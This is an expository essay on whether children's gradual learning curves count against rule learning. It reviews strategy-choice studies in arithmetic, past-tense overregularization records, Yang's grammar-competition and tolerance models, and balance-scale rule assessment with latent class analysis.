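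Only the first of these involves learning a new rule, and the last is easy to overlook. Suppose half of a child's problems are easy and half are hard. Recall gives the child the right answer on 95 percent of easy problems and 50 percent of hard ones, while counting gives it on 80 percent of either. If the child recalls on a random half of the problems and counts on the rest, accuracy is about 76 percent. If the child learns to recall on the easy problems and count on the hard ones, accuracy rises to 87.5 percent, even though the child has learned no new strategy, carries out the old ones no better and uses each as often as before.

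The example also shows why researchers can't just plug observed accuracies into the mixture formula. Recall would appear to have improved from 72.5 to 95 percent, even though only the set of problems on which the child used it had changed. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviews a remedy that Siegler and Lemaire introduced in 1997. People solve one set of problems however they like and each of the other sets with one prescribed strategy, so researchers can measure how well each strategy works when people can't save it for the problems that suit it.

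The waves in Siegler's diagrams were sketches, but Van der Ven, Boom and colleagues (2012) fitted such waves to data in *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning*. They tested 98 children who were learning single-digit multiplication, once a week for eight weeks, and recorded both strategy and accuracy. Their type of model places each child on a hidden scale of development and estimates where the child starts and how fast the child moves. The child's position on the scale determines only the probability of using each strategy.

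A simplified version for the three addition strategies shows how this produces waves. Let *θ* be the child's position. The probability of using either the min strategy or recall is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* + 2))), and the probability of using recall is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − 2))). Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability of using the min strategy, and subtracting the first from 1 gives the probability of counting from one. The last column assumes that counting from one is right 70 percent of the time, the min strategy 90 percent and recall 98 percent. All of these numbers are invented.

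| Position (*θ*) | Counting from one (%) | Min strategy (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 72 |
| −2 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 80 |
| 0 | 12 | 76 | 12 | 89 |
| 2 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 94 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 88 | 97 |

Accuracy rises all the way down the table, but the min strategy's share rises and then falls. In the last row, the child gets almost everything right but hardly uses a rule. High accuracy on small sums is therefore poor evidence that a child is using a rule.

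Van der Ven and colleagues concluded that their data confirmed the overlapping waves. Children who started with more mature strategies also tended to start out more accurate, and changes in strategy went with changes in accuracy. This is consistent with shifts between strategies driving the accuracy curve. But working memory predicted both the strategies children chose and their accuracy, so some of the connection may come from a shared cause.

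The same kind of model can handle children who return to earlier strategies. De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, showed 66 Dutch eleven-year-olds chains of interlocking gears and asked which way the last gear would turn. A child can trace the motion from gear to gear, or label the gears left and right alternately. The most abstract method is to count the gears, since the last turns the opposite way to the first if the number is even and the same way if it is odd. Overall, the strategies came in the expected order, from tracing to counting, but children moved in both directions and sometimes skipped a strategy.

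### When the old strategy gives wrong answers

A child who knows the min strategy loses little by counting from one, since both methods give the right answer. Continuing to use a correct method after learning a better one is less surprising than continuing to use a wrong one after learning a rule that works. Brown's children made an error when they left out a required ending, so the addition studies alone can't refute his premise in their case.

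Alibali (1999), in *How Children Change Their Minds*, studied problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, which many American children get wrong by adding up all the numbers, or all those before the equals sign. The 143 third- and fourth-graders in the study had got all six problems wrong on a first test. Some then received no help, some were told only whether their answers were right, and others were also taught a principle, an analogy or a specific procedure. Alibali recorded the strategies the children expressed before and after, in both speech and gesture. For example, a child might say that she had added the numbers on the left while pointing to all four numbers in the problem.

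Gradual change was the most common pattern, with old and new strategies overlapping. But many children replaced their strategies abruptly, especially those who started with few strategies and those who had learned the procedure. "Gradual" here means that strategies overlapped between two tests. The session lasted only about 40 minutes, so the study can't show how long children would have kept the wrong strategies.

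According to Bower, the abrupt learners did much worse than the gradual learners when the equations involved multiplication instead of addition. If sudden change were a sign that a child had acquired a rule, the abrupt learners should have done best on unfamiliar problems. Some of the difference may come from the teaching, since teaching the procedure produced more abrupt change and also helped less with the new problems. Still, a child who suddenly learns to "add these two numbers" may well have picked up a narrower method than one who changed slowly.

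Preschoolers learning that other people can be mistaken show even messier records. In a false-belief test, a child might watch someone move a ball from a basket to a toy box while a friend is away, then say where the friend will look for it. Science News' *Learning curve not so smooth* (2016) reports that Sara Baker of the University of Cambridge and colleagues tested 52 children repeatedly between the ages of three and five. Nine passed from the start. Of the other 43, five went suddenly from failing to passing, 22 improved less regularly, ten passed sometimes and failed sometimes throughout, four never improved, and two had inconclusive records. None of the 22 improved steadily, and Baker's team suspected that smooth curves in this field came from averaging over children.

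These results support the idea that a child can show an ability one week and not the next, but they reveal less than the addition studies because the researchers recorded only a pass or a fail on each test. A child who guesses between two locations will pass half the time. The researchers also alternated between two kinds of test, so a child who could manage only one kind would appear to gain and lose the ability repeatedly.

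In some tasks, frequent testing has revealed sudden learning that researchers had missed. Flynn, Pine and Lewis (2006), in *The microgenetic method*, describe a study by Matthias Schlagmüller and Wolfgang Schneider in which children aged eight to twelve had to memorise 20 picture cards. Sorting the cards into categories, such as animals and vehicles, makes them easier to remember. Comparisons between age groups had suggested that children get better at sorting gradually. But when Schlagmüller and Schneider tested the same children nine times in eleven weeks, individuals "jumped" from random arrangements to nearly perfect sorting. Children therefore often, but not always, use old and new strategies side by side for months.

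### How counting gives way to recall

Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a mechanism for the waves in 1984. In their strategy choice theory, a child's memory links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong, and the links have different strengths. The version that Siegler described in 1988 works like this:

1. The child picks a strategy. The chance of picking it is proportional to its strength, which depends on how fast and accurate it has been on this problem and on others.
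2. If the child picks counting, the child counts. If the child picks recall, an answer comes to mind with a probability proportional to the strength of its link.
3. If the recalled answer's link is stronger than a threshold, called the confidence criterion, the child says it. Otherwise the child goes back to the first step.
4. Whatever answer the child gives, its link to the problem gets stronger.

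For 2 + 1, the link to 3 might hold 80 percent of the total strength, so the child will usually recall 3 and be confident enough to say it. For 3 + 5, the strength may be spread over several answers, none of which passes the criterion, so the child counts. Each time the child counts correctly, the link between 3 + 5 and 8 gets a little stronger. After enough repetitions it passes the criterion, and the child can recall the answer instead of counting. The more accurately the child counts, the sooner this happens.

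Easy sums pass the criterion earlier than hard ones, so counting declines gradually across a whole test even if the child switches fairly quickly on each sum. The theory also explains some characteristic mistakes. Children who work out 8 × 4 by adding fours sometimes add one four too many or too few and get 36 or 28. The same wrong answers are common when children recall products from memory, as expected if they memorized the answers they had worked out.

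The theory explains less well how a new rule spreads. A newly discovered strategy has no record of success, so Siegler gave new strategies temporary "novelty points" to get them tried. A later model by Shrager and Siegler, *SCADS* (1998), discovers the min strategy by itself and at first applies it narrowly, as children do. But Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, point out that strategies replace one another far faster in SCADS than they did in children. The model is least accurate about the long delay between discovery and regular use, which matters most to the argument about gradual curves.

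*A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) rebuilds the 1984 theory as a neural network that learns to count up and to add numbers from 1 to 5. For each sum, the network produces a probability for every possible answer. If a program finds that these probabilities are too spread out, the system treats the network as unsure and works out the sum by finger-counting, which depends on the counting the network has learned so far. The result then becomes a training example for direct recall.

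Accuracy on addition began with a plateau, rose quickly, levelled off briefly and then climbed slowly to nearly 100 percent. Finger-counting rose to a peak during the first part and then declined unevenly to zero. Early in training, the network's guesses for 3 + 4 were scattered over answers such as 3, 4 and 5, and by the end it gave nearly all the probability to 7. The network therefore reproduces one wave, the rise and fall of a backup strategy. Rahman and Shrager supplied the finger-counting strategy, and they have yet to model the discovery of strategies or the choice among many of them. By the end of training the system was recalling all its sums, so its slow rise in accuracy ended with the system no longer using the finger-counting rule.

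### Whether the records can be trusted

Most of this evidence depends on children's descriptions of what they did. The solution times in Siegler's 1987 study suggest that these descriptions are mostly accurate, but children tend to report a new strategy late. With problems like 18 + 5 − 5, Siegler and Stern assumed that a child was using the shortcut without knowing it if the child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but claimed to have added and subtracted. Almost 90 percent of the children did this before they first reported the shortcut. The four-second limit is somewhat arbitrary, but average times fell from 12 seconds on the three preceding trials to under 3 seconds. If reports lag behind discoveries, the gap between finding a strategy and using it regularly is even longer than the reports suggest.

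Dense testing is a more serious problem because it changes how children learn. Flynn and colleagues warn that repeated testing produces practice effects and can bore children. They say researchers need control groups to separate the effect of the study from ordinary development. The choice of problems also matters, since the children in Siegler and Stern's study discovered the shortcut earlier when every practice problem allowed it than when only half did. Asking "How did you solve it?" after every problem might well speed up the spread of a strategy, because Crowley and Siegler found that explaining a strategy helps children keep using it. Siegler, however, describes such questions as "non-reactive", meaning that they don't alter what children do.

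These studies therefore can't show how many weeks a child would take in an ordinary classroom. The practice, feedback and questions probably shortened the delay between discovering a strategy and using it regularly, so they don't explain why there was a delay. It is harder to know how widely the results apply. Researchers have mostly chosen tasks in which strategies, such as counting on fingers, are easy to see, and Bower notes that some mental abilities may not involve enough different strategies to study in this way.

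### Whether a strategy is a rule

A researcher who writes "min strategy" next to a trial is classifying what the child did on that trial, which doesn't establish whether the child has a procedure that would work on every sum. Hansen and colleagues made this point with a model that learns by trial and error, starting from what preschoolers already know about counting. The model has no stored min strategy. On each sum, it chooses one small action at a time, such as saying the next number or going straight to the end of a count it has done many times. Sometimes the resulting sequence is what an observer would call the min strategy.

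This model produced overlapping waves roughly like the children's, but it learned which actions to take separately for each of its ten sums, none with a total above 5. It had no general method to apply to 2 + 23. A learner that lacks a rule can therefore produce overlapping waves, so the waves alone don't show that the children had one. Children who had discovered the min strategy on small numbers used it even more on large sums such as 2 + 23. This is better evidence of a rule, because a method tied to particular small sums couldn't have solved the large ones.

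The shortcut for 18 + 5 − 5 does worse on the same kind of test. In the last session, Siegler and Stern gave children problems of the form A + B + B, where the first number is not the answer. Children who had practised only on problems that allowed the shortcut were more likely than the others to use it on these too. The original problems can't distinguish a child who follows a rule, checking that the second number is added and then taken away, from one who uses a heuristic, noticing only that two numbers match.

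Even in the study that best supports Siegler's theory, one of the eight children never found the min strategy. That child's accuracy could still have risen smoothly over the eleven weeks as the child counted more carefully and remembered more answers, and so could the accuracy of a child who found the strategy early but seldom used it. The records show that a child can discover a rule weeks before using it reliably, but slow improvement alone is no reason to assume that a child has discovered one.

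## Children's recorded speech and the past-tense dispute

Researchers cannot watch a child add "-ed" to a verb the way Siegler could watch a child count on from the larger number. A two-year-old who says "walked" may have applied a rule to "walk" or may be repeating a word she has heard. Researchers have therefore paid most attention to errors such as "goed" and "comed", which children begin to make after months of saying "went" and "came" correctly. Children are unlikely to have copied these forms, since adults make such errors only about once in 25,000 opportunities. This makes irregular verbs diagnostic, because a child relying on memory should say "went" or just "go", while a child with a general rule may say "goed".

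Gary Marcus, who later wrote about MathGLM, led the largest early study of these errors, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker, Ullman and colleagues, 1992). It examined 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5 percent, and children used irregular forms correctly for a long period before their first error. The researchers proposed that children remember irregular forms and also have a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but when memory fails, the rule applies and the child says "goed".

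### Dating the rule

If the rule produces the errors, a child's first error might show when the child acquired it. McClelland and Patterson report that Marcus's team read the records this way. The team noted that Adam's first error fell within three months in which his regular marking rose from 0 to 100 percent. (Marking means supplying the ending where the sentence needs it, as in "I walked yesterday".)

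James Hoeffner re-analysed the records of Adam, Eve and Sarah in his 1996 dissertation. He pointed out that one could just as easily say that Adam's first error fell within six months in which his past-tense marking rose gradually from 24 to 44 percent. The monthly figures jump up and down, so the size of the rise depends on which months one chooses as the start and end.

Adam's 100 percent came from a month with only eight observations. A child who supplied the ending 70 percent of the time would get all eight right in about 6 percent of such months, and would have about an even chance of at least one perfect month in twelve such months.

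Hoeffner also went back to the transcripts and added periods that the earlier analysis had left out. Two raters independently decided whether each context required a past tense before they saw which form the child had used. He then fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of supplying the ending change by a constant factor with each month of age. For example, a rise from 10 to 90 percent over a year means the odds grow by about 44 percent a month. This smooth curve fitted well. If marking had jumped at the child's first error, adding that error as a predictor should have improved the fit, but it did not reliably do so for any of the three children.

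With so few observations, the regression could have missed a small jump. But all three children took about a year to go from very little marking to fairly reliable marking. Such a slow rise easily fits a rule that a child applies in a growing share of cases, and is hard to reconcile with one that the child discovers in a single moment and always uses afterward.

Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, gave averages instead of monthly figures. Adam supplied the regular past-tense ending 8 percent of the time before his first error like "breaked" and 73 percent during the period when he made such errors. Sarah's rate rose from 44 to 85 percent and Eve's from 11 to 66. Marcus took this as a sign that the errors were tied to acquiring a rule. The averages show that marking and errors increased together, but they can't show a jump, because a child whose marking rose in a straight line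 from 0 to 100 percent would also average 25 percent in the first half of the record and 75 percent in the second.

### How much of a child's speech the recordings catch

Even the date of a child's first error is uncertain. In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Michael Maratsos estimated that the recordings covered about 45 minutes of Adam's speech a week, or roughly 2 percent if Adam talked for 40 hours a week. At that rate, a child who made an error like "goed" five times a week would be recorded making it about once every ten weeks, so the first recorded error could easily come months after the child's first error.

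Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, had a much fuller record of one boy, whom they called Brian. His mother recorded him for about an hour a day, five days a week, from his second birthday until he was three years and two months old, capturing about 8 to 10 percent of his speech. After that, the recordings covered one week a month. His first past-tense error came at two years and five months, in a sample where he got a fifth of his irregular past tenses wrong. Eleven of the next 34 samples contained no such errors, and nine of those eleven came before he was two years and ten months old. From that age he made errors continuously for a while, and his error rate peaked at 43.5 percent a month later. With recordings as sparse as Adam's, a researcher might have dated the start of the errors anywhere in the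 five months between the first error and the continuous run.

Sparse recordings also make errors look rarer than they were. Maslen and colleagues cite Maratsos's finding that Adam's error rate was 3.6 percent overall but 54 percent on verbs that appeared fewer than ten times in his transcripts. Common verbs dominate the total, and children probably learn those quickly. A child who gets a verb wrong a quarter of the time for one month, and never again, will have an error rate of about 1 percent on that verb over two years.

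Maratsos used these figures against the idea that a remembered irregular form immediately blocks the rule. Children can use both the correct and the regularised form of the same verb for weeks or months, sometimes within one recording. He argued that the two forms compete until the child has heard the irregular one often enough. This looks like the overlapping strategies in children's arithmetic. But Maratsos did not think competition counted against rules, because a theory with explicit rules can include it just as well as a neural network can.

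### A rule before the first error, and an error without a rule

Marcus's team had already explained how a child could have the rule without making errors. In *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an early version of the monograph, they suggested that children must learn that English requires them to mark the past tense. Until then, a child who can't remember "went" may just say "go". If memory fails 4 percent of the time, but the child tries to mark the past on only a tenth of the occasions that need it, errors like "goed" will appear in only 0.4 percent of cases, and most samples will contain none. The team added that the rule itself might take time to develop, and at first be "not applied with perfect reliability".

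These two allowances mostly reconcile having a rule with improving gradually. Even if a child has had the rule throughout, marking could rise because the child tries to mark the past more often, or because the rule works more often when the child tries. The allowances also make the first error a poor guide to when the child acquired the rule.

In the two months before her first error, Eve supplied the past tense of irregular verbs 100 and 75 percent of the time it was required, but over roughly the same period she supplied the regular ending only 11 percent of the time. Since she was already marking the past on most irregular verbs, she probably still had something to learn about "-ed" itself, and not only that English marks tense. This is thin evidence, from two months of one toddler's speech, but it supports the team's claim that the errors were connected with learning the regular ending.

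She need not have learned an explicit rule. Hoeffner (1992), in *Are Rules a Thing of the Past?*, trained a connectionist network to produce the sounds of verbs from representations of their meanings. The network learned an artificial language of 200 verbs, 20 of them with irregular past tenses. It began with 30 verbs and received four new ones on each pass through the data, so the number of regular verbs never surged. For the first ten passes it averaged 93 percent correct on irregular past tenses and never overregularized. At the twelfth pass it began to produce forms like "goed", and its accuracy on irregulars fell to 73 percent. These errors started to decline around the forty-fourth pass, and by the end of training the network got every irregular past tense right.

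Nobody had given this network a rule, and it learned through small adjustments to its connections, yet its errors began abruptly after a long period of correct answers. It also added the regular ending to new verbs, so one could argue that it had acquired something equivalent to a rule. But that depends on how far it could extend the ending to unfamiliar verbs, and neither the timing of its first error nor the shape of its accuracy curve shows this.

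### Gradual over time or graded across verbs

McClelland and Patterson's dispute with Pinker extended beyond timing to the effects of a verb's sound and meaning. They argued that these should not affect a symbolic rule but should affect how a single connectionist network uses the regular ending. They concluded that the evidence favoured the network on this point too.

Pinker and Michael Ullman replied that the issue was whether people combine a verb stem with an ending in a structured way, not gradedness. On their account, a speaker can attach "-ed" to anything that counts as a verb, however little it resembles verbs the speaker already knows. That claim is about which verbs the rule covers, and it leaves open how quickly a child comes to use the rule. Marcus had made a similar claim in 1996, when he wrote that rules apply "in an all-or-none fashion" to any item of the right kind.

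This reply seems logically right, but accepting it means giving up something Pinker had said. His "Eureka" moment was a claim about timing, and the children's records are evidence against it if the child is supposed to use the rule consistently afterwards. The records are not evidence against the claim that the rule covers every verb, which researchers have to test by comparing different verbs.

One comparison uses verbs that sound alike. A bell "rang", but soldiers "ringed" the city, because the second verb comes from the noun "ring". Marcus argued that a rule explains this easily, since the second verb has no irregular past tense in memory and the speaker therefore adds "-ed". A network that works only from sounds would have to give both verbs the same past tense. Hoeffner's network avoided this problem by starting from meaning.

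McClelland and Patterson answered by citing Michael Ramscar's experiments on invented verbs such as "frink". When the context suggested drinking, people typically chose "frank" as the past tense. When it suggested blinking, they were more likely to choose "frinked". A defender of rules might explain these choices by saying that the drinking context brought "drank" to mind, and that people used the rule when nothing came to mind. But the rule theory also predicts that people's ratings should depend on whether they think the verb came from a noun, and this made no difference to the ratings.

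Albright and Hayes found that sound matters even for regular forms. Their collection included more than 300 English verbs that end in sounds like the final ones in "rush" and "laugh", and all of them were regular. People rated the regular past tense of an invented verb higher when the verb belonged to a reliable group like this, even after the researchers allowed for competition from irregular patterns. This result counts against a rule that works alone and treats every verb identically. It is weaker evidence against a rule if people also memorise some regular forms, as Pinker and Ullman allowed, because those memories could make a familiar-sounding form seem better.

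Shirai and Anderson found a similar pattern in children's speech. Children at first use the past tense mainly for brief events with an endpoint and a result, as in "I dropped it", and only gradually extend it to other events. Part of the slow rise in past-tense marking may therefore come from averaging over kinds of event. The pattern fits both a network that starts from typical examples and a child who has a general way to form the past tense but at first thinks it suits only completed events. Separating these explanations would require knowing which form a child uses when she clearly intends to mark an untypical event as past.

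### Grammars that compete

The linguist Charles Yang developed a theory in which grammars are discrete but learning is gradual. Yang (2018) calls it variational learning in *Three Equations*. The child has several possible grammars, each with a probability that determines how often it is used, and picks one at random to interpret each sentence. If that grammar can handle the sentence, its probability goes up; otherwise it goes down.

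Yang's main example is the English requirement that sentences have subjects. Young English-speaking children often leave them out, as in "want cookies". Let grammar A require a subject, as English does, and let grammar B allow the child to drop one when it is obvious from the conversation, as Chinese does. Their probabilities are *p* and *q*, which add up to 1, and *γ* sets the size of each adjustment. If the child picks A and it succeeds, the new probability of A is

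*p*′ = *p* + *γq*.

If A fails, its new probability is (1 − *γ*)*p*. The same rule applies to B with the letters exchanged.

Suppose the probability of A, *p*, is 0.30, the probability of B, *q*, is 0.70, and *γ* is 0.02. The child hears "There is a car coming". B can't account for the word "there", which refers to nothing and is present only because English needs a subject. If the child picked A, the probability of A rises to 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.314. If the child picked B, B fails and its probability falls to 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686, which also leaves A at 0.314.

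Most sentences don't help the child choose between the grammars. Both can handle "Daddy is eating toast", so whichever one the child picks gains probability. A, the English grammar, gains 0.014 if the child picks it, which happens 30 percent of the time, and loses 0.006 if the child picks B, which happens 70 percent of the time, so the changes cancel out on average. Only sentences that B can't handle move the child towards English.

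If a fraction *c* of sentences are of this kind, the expected gain for A works out to *γcq* per sentence. On average, each sentence therefore closes a fraction *γc* of the remaining gap, and the result is the same smooth curve as in the traditional theory of conditioning. According to Yang, sentences with subjects like "there" make up about 1 percent of what English-speaking children hear, while the sentences that identify Italian make up about 10 percent. With the same invented starting point and *γ* as before, the average share of use of the correct grammar would be:

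| Sentences heard | When 1% are informative (%) | When 10% are informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 91 |
| 2,000 | 53 | 99 |
| 5,000 | 74 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 100 |

In Yang's model, a grammar either applies to a given sentence or doesn't, as Brown said of rules, yet the accuracy curve is gradual. The model is therefore a counterexample to the first premise of the argument from gradual curves.

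A counterexample shows only that rules could produce gradual accuracy curves. Yang's evidence that children do learn this way comes from differences between languages and from children's errors. Children learning Italian or Chinese use subjects much as adults do by about age two, while children learning English take until three or later, as expected if English learners hear fewer informative sentences.

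Chinese speakers can drop the subject when they move a word like "tomorrow" to the front of a sentence, but not when they move the object there. English-speaking children make errors that follow a similar pattern, although they have never heard Chinese. Adam left out the subject in 114 questions of the "Where going?" type, but in only six of his 215 questions about an object. A child who dropped subjects only because long sentences are hard would have no obvious reason to make this distinction. Another account of questions might explain the pattern, but it is much better evidence for a second grammar than a slow rise in the use of subjects would be.

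### A threshold for becoming a rule

Yang does not explain "-ed" this way. He thinks that children learn the rule abruptly after a long period of memorising past tenses one by one, and his Tolerance Principle predicts when this should happen. If a rule could apply to *N* items that the learner knows, and *e* of them are exceptions, the learner will treat it as a general rule only if

*e* ≤ *N* / ln *N*,

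where ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from an argument about speed. A speaker with a rule has to check that a verb isn't one of the *e* exceptions before applying the rule, which takes up to *e* steps. A speaker without one has to find the verb in a list of all *N* verbs. If the list runs from common to rare and each verb's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the search takes about *N* / ln *N* steps on average. If there are more than about *N* / ln *N* exceptions, memorising every verb is quicker.

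Among the 200 most frequent past-tense verbs in a large sample of speech to children, 76 are irregular. The limit for 200 verbs is 37 irregulars, so a child who knew only these verbs should have no general rule. Adam made his first recorded error at two years and eleven months. By then he had used 300 different verbs in his transcripts, 57 of them irregular. The limit for 300 is about 53, so on these numbers he shouldn't have had the rule yet. Yang suggests that the transcripts missed some of Adam's regular verbs, which tend to be rarer. This is plausible, since 31 more regular verbs would have been enough, but adjusting the count after the fact weakens the match as evidence for an exact threshold.

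Under the formula, a child whose verbs include 57 exceptions has no rule at 330 verbs but has one at 331. The child's accuracy on familiar regular verbs might hardly change at that point, because the child could have already memorised "walked" and "played" and would say the same words after acquiring the rule. The change would show up on new verbs, or in errors like "goed". An accuracy curve for familiar verbs could therefore be smooth even if the child had acquired the rule overnight.

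Experiments with infants have found a sharp limit on how many exceptions a rule can have and still be learned, close to the limit the Tolerance Principle predicts. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, describe work by Shi and Emond, who played 16 sentences to 14-month-olds. The infants learned a word-order rule when 11 sentences followed it and 5 didn't, but not when 10 followed it and 6 didn't. The principle's formula puts the limit for 16 sentences at 5.77 exceptions.

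Friedman and colleagues then tested the principle on BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences made of random invented words. In rule-following sentences, three words appeared and then reappeared with the first two swapped, while in exceptions the last two were swapped. They varied the number of sentences and the proportion of exceptions. They tested each model on 1,000 pairs of sentences made from new words, checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the trained order than to an order it had never seen.

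Accuracy fell gradually as the proportion of exceptions rose, and models often did well with far more exceptions than the principle allows. To look for a sudden drop, the researchers fitted one straight line to the results below the predicted limit and another to those above it. None of the six comparisons showed a significant jump between the lines. A simpler task, in which strings of 16 binary digits usually began with 1, gave a similar result.

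Repetition also mattered, although the principle counts only different items. Models that saw 4,000 sentences ten times each did about as well as models that saw 10,000 sentences four times each. Even when the word-order rule had no exceptions, the models needed thousands of sentences to learn it, while infants in earlier studies had learned from eight. Friedman and colleagues concluded that BabyBERTa learns by a different mechanism from human infants.

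The principle clearly fails for this network, but the gradual decline is weak evidence of how any one copy learned. Each point on the graph came from copies that had finished training on a particular mixture of sentences, so the horizontal axis showed the proportion of exceptions rather than time. The decline could be gradual even if each copy learned the word order suddenly partway through training.

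## Answer patterns on the balance scale, in children and simulated networks

In 1976 Siegler built a test around diagnostic items, using a balance-scale task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had devised in the 1950s.

The scale has evenly spaced pegs on both sides of a pivot. The experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child then says whether the beam would tip left, tip right or balance if the pin were removed. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down.

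Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

- Rule I: compare only the weights, and say "balance" if they are equal.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and compare the distances only if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: always consider both, but guess if one side has more weight and the other has its weights farther out.
- Rule IV: compare the torques.

Only Rule IV is a rule in the sense used so far, because it alone is right for every balance problem. The others are heuristics that a child applies consistently. But Rule II is right whenever the weights are equal, so a child who moves from Rule I to Rule II gains a rule for those problems. Most of the argument about sudden change concerns this step.

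*The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists how often each rule should give the right answer on each type of problem. Siegler's test had 24 problems, four of each type below. The last row gives each rule's expected total score, in percent.

| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
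| Different weights, same distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same weights, different distances | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more weight falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more distance falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, beam balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| All 24 problems | 50 | 67 | 67 | 100 |

Rule II and Rule III produce the same total, so a child who moved from one to the other would have a flat accuracy curve despite having changed method on half the problems. The separate rows would show the change immediately.

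### A problem on which better understanding lowers the score

Suppose there is one weight on the fifth peg on the left and two weights on the third peg on the right. The torques are 1 × 5 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the right side falls. A child using Rule I correctly says "right" because that side has more weights. Rule II gives the same answer, since the weights differ. A child using Rule III realises that distance matters too but doesn't know how to combine it with weight, so the child guesses, with a one in three chance of answering correctly.

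Some older children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. They get 1 + 5 = 6 on the left and 2 + 3 = 5 on the right, so they always say "left", which is wrong. If the experimenter moves the two weights on the right out to the fourth peg, both sums are 6 and these children say "balance", which is wrong because the torques are now 5 and 8. A child who guessed would give a mixture of answers to both problems, so a few problems like these can distinguish adding from guessing.

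Accuracy on this type of problem can therefore fall from 100 percent to 33 percent or even zero as a child understands the scale better, and return to 100 percent only when the child learns to multiply. Someone who saw only that curve might think the child was forgetting, just as a child who starts saying "goed" instead of "went" can seem to be getting worse at grammar.

### From a cutoff to latent classes

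Siegler compared each child's answers with the predictions of each rule. According to McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, he credited a child with a rule if fewer than four of the 24 answers differed from its predictions, and about 90 percent of children fitted one of the four rules. This is strong evidence that those children weren't answering at random, because a child who guessed on every problem would have less than one chance in ten million of fitting Rule I that well.

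It is much weaker evidence about how children change. Rule I and Rule II give different answers only on the four problems with equal weights and different distances, which Siegler called distance problems. A child who got two of these right, and otherwise answered as both rules predict, would depart from each rule only twice and so would fit both by the cutoff alone.

Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas replaced the cutoff with latent class analysis. This statistical method assumes that each child belongs to one of several hidden groups, or classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each problem. The probability of a child's whole set of answers **r** is then

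P(**r**) = Σ_*c* P(*c*) × Π_*i* P(*r_i* | *c*),

where P(*c*) is the share of children in class *c*, and P(*r_i* | *c*) is the probability that a child in that class gives answer *r_i* to problem *i*. A computer finds the class sizes and probabilities that best account for everyone's answers. Researchers then compare models with different numbers of classes, and check whether the classes look like Siegler's rules.

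In a study published in 2001, Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children a test with three distance problems. Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* reprints the estimates from that study. In these estimates, 52 percent of the children belonged to a Rule I class and had a 2 percent chance of getting each distance problem right. Another 39 percent belonged to a Rule II class and had a 90 percent chance, and the remaining 9 percent had a 16 percent chance. The next table compares the scores these classes predict with the scores expected if children's chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

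| Distance problems right, out of three | Predicted by the classes (% of children) | Predicted by an even spread (% of children) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 25 |
| 1 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 28 | 25 |

Scores bunched at the two ends are evidence against an even spread of scores, but not against every kind of continuum. Suppose each child's chance of being right is 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*)), where *θ* is again the child's position on a scale of development, and children are spread evenly from *θ* = −6 to *θ* = 6. About 63 percent of them will have a chance below 10 percent or above 90 percent, even though every child's chance rises smoothly through the middle. A gap in the scores therefore shows that few children are in between at any one time, but not that children jump from one end to the other.

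The method can also miss children who are between rules. With the estimates above, a child who gets two of the three distance problems right has a 94 percent chance of belonging to the Rule II class, judging by those problems alone. The analysis would treat the wrong answer as a slip, even if the child considered distance only two-thirds of the time.

Latent class analysis found differences that Siegler's cutoff had missed. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) applied it to 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. It found distinct rules, but some weren't Siegler's, and those in the transitional period were hard to identify. None of the pupils had the correct rule. The same analysis failed to fit the answers of McClelland's 1989 simulated network, although the network had seemed to follow Siegler's rules.

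Jansen and van der Maas (2002), in *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, tested 805 people aged 5 to 19 and found both consistent and inconsistent use of rules. They proposed a restricted version of Siegler's overlapping waves model, in which some transitions are sudden and others gradual.

### Looking for the moment of change

Jansen and van der Maas designed their 2001 study to observe children moving from Rule I to Rule II. They used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in a cause can produce an abrupt change in an effect. The cause here was how noticeable the distances were.

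The children answered nine distance problems in a row. The weights on the left always sat on the first peg. An equal number on the right started on the second peg, moved out by one peg per problem until they reached the sixth, and then came back. The difference in distance therefore rose from one to five and fell back to one. A child who follows Rule I says "balance" every time, and a child who follows Rule II is always right. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a child who switches partway might produce any of these:

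- 000111111, a sudden jump. The child starts to use distance when the difference reaches four, and never stops.
- 000111100, called hysteresis. The child starts at four but keeps using distance until the difference has fallen to two.
- 000111000, called the Maxwell pattern. The child is right whenever the difference is at least four.

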